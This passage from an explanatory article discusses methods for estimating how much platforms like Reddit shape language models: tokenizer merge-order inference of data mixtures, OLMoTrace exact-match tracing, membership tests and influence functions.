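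Suppose a corpus contains forum posts and news. Pair A occurs 30 times per thousand words in forum posts and 10 times in news, while pair B occurs 20 times in both. If the tokenizer merged A before B, the forum share $\alpha$ must satisfy $30\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) \ge 20$, so forum posts made up at least half the text. Thousands of merges give thousands of such conditions:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m_t}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

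Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of source $i$, $m_t$ is the pair merged at step $t$, and $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ is the frequency of pair $p$ in a sample of source $i$ at that step. A program finds the shares that violate these conditions least.

In tests on known mixtures, the method was very accurate for languages, which have very different letter combinations. It was less accurate for five kinds of text: web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The published error corresponds to roughly 1.3 percentage points per category, compared with about 20 for random guessing. Accuracy fell sharply when the sample was a different kind of text from the tokenizer's training data.

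Hayase and colleagues had no category for a social platform. Someone could add samples from Reddit and X, but these would share much of their vocabulary with other web pages. The method's error is more than a percentage point under good conditions, so it might detect a platform that supplied a fifth of the text but miss one that supplied 2 percent.

The estimate also describes the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text the model trained on. For the first Llama model, the method estimated that books made up 23 percent of the tokenizer's text, while Meta had reported 4.5 percent for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer on a different mixture. Similarly, GPT-J has Reddit usernames in its vocabulary because it inherited GPT-2's tokenizer.

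### Tracing answers to training documents

Developers of fully open models publish the training text, so anyone can search it. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long, unusual stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data. It displays the documents that contain them. A researcher could use such a tool to measure what share of the matching documents come from Reddit and compare that with Reddit's share of the corpus.

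An exact match between a model's output and a Reddit comment doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase there. The same phrase can occur in a hundred news articles, and the model might have produced it without any of these sources. Exact matching also misses the effects that matter most here, because a model can learn to be sarcastic, or to favour rent control, without repeating any comment.

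For closed models, researchers can try to test whether a particular post was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unexpectedly well. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many of these tests did little better than guessing once developers had removed duplicates. Even a successful test would show only that the model had trained on the post.

Influence functions try to estimate the effect itself. They ask how a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a left-wing answer, the estimate for a document $z$ is

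$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the document, which gives the direction in which training on that document changes the parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the total loss curves around the current parameters. The first factor converts the change in parameters into a change in the answer. Summing $I(z)$ over all of a platform's documents gives a rough estimate of the platform's influence.

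In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version of influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a model's output, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential documents often shared an idea with the output rather than its exact words, so the method can find connections that a text search would miss.

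The formula assumes a small change to a model that has finished learning. Removing every Reddit comment is a large change, and its effect may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each comment separately. The matrix $H$ is also far too big to calculate exactly for a language model. Researchers could check the estimates by training small models with and without a platform's text and comparing the predicted change with the actual one. If the two matched across several platforms and amounts of text, researchers would have better grounds for using influence estimates on models too expensive to retrain.
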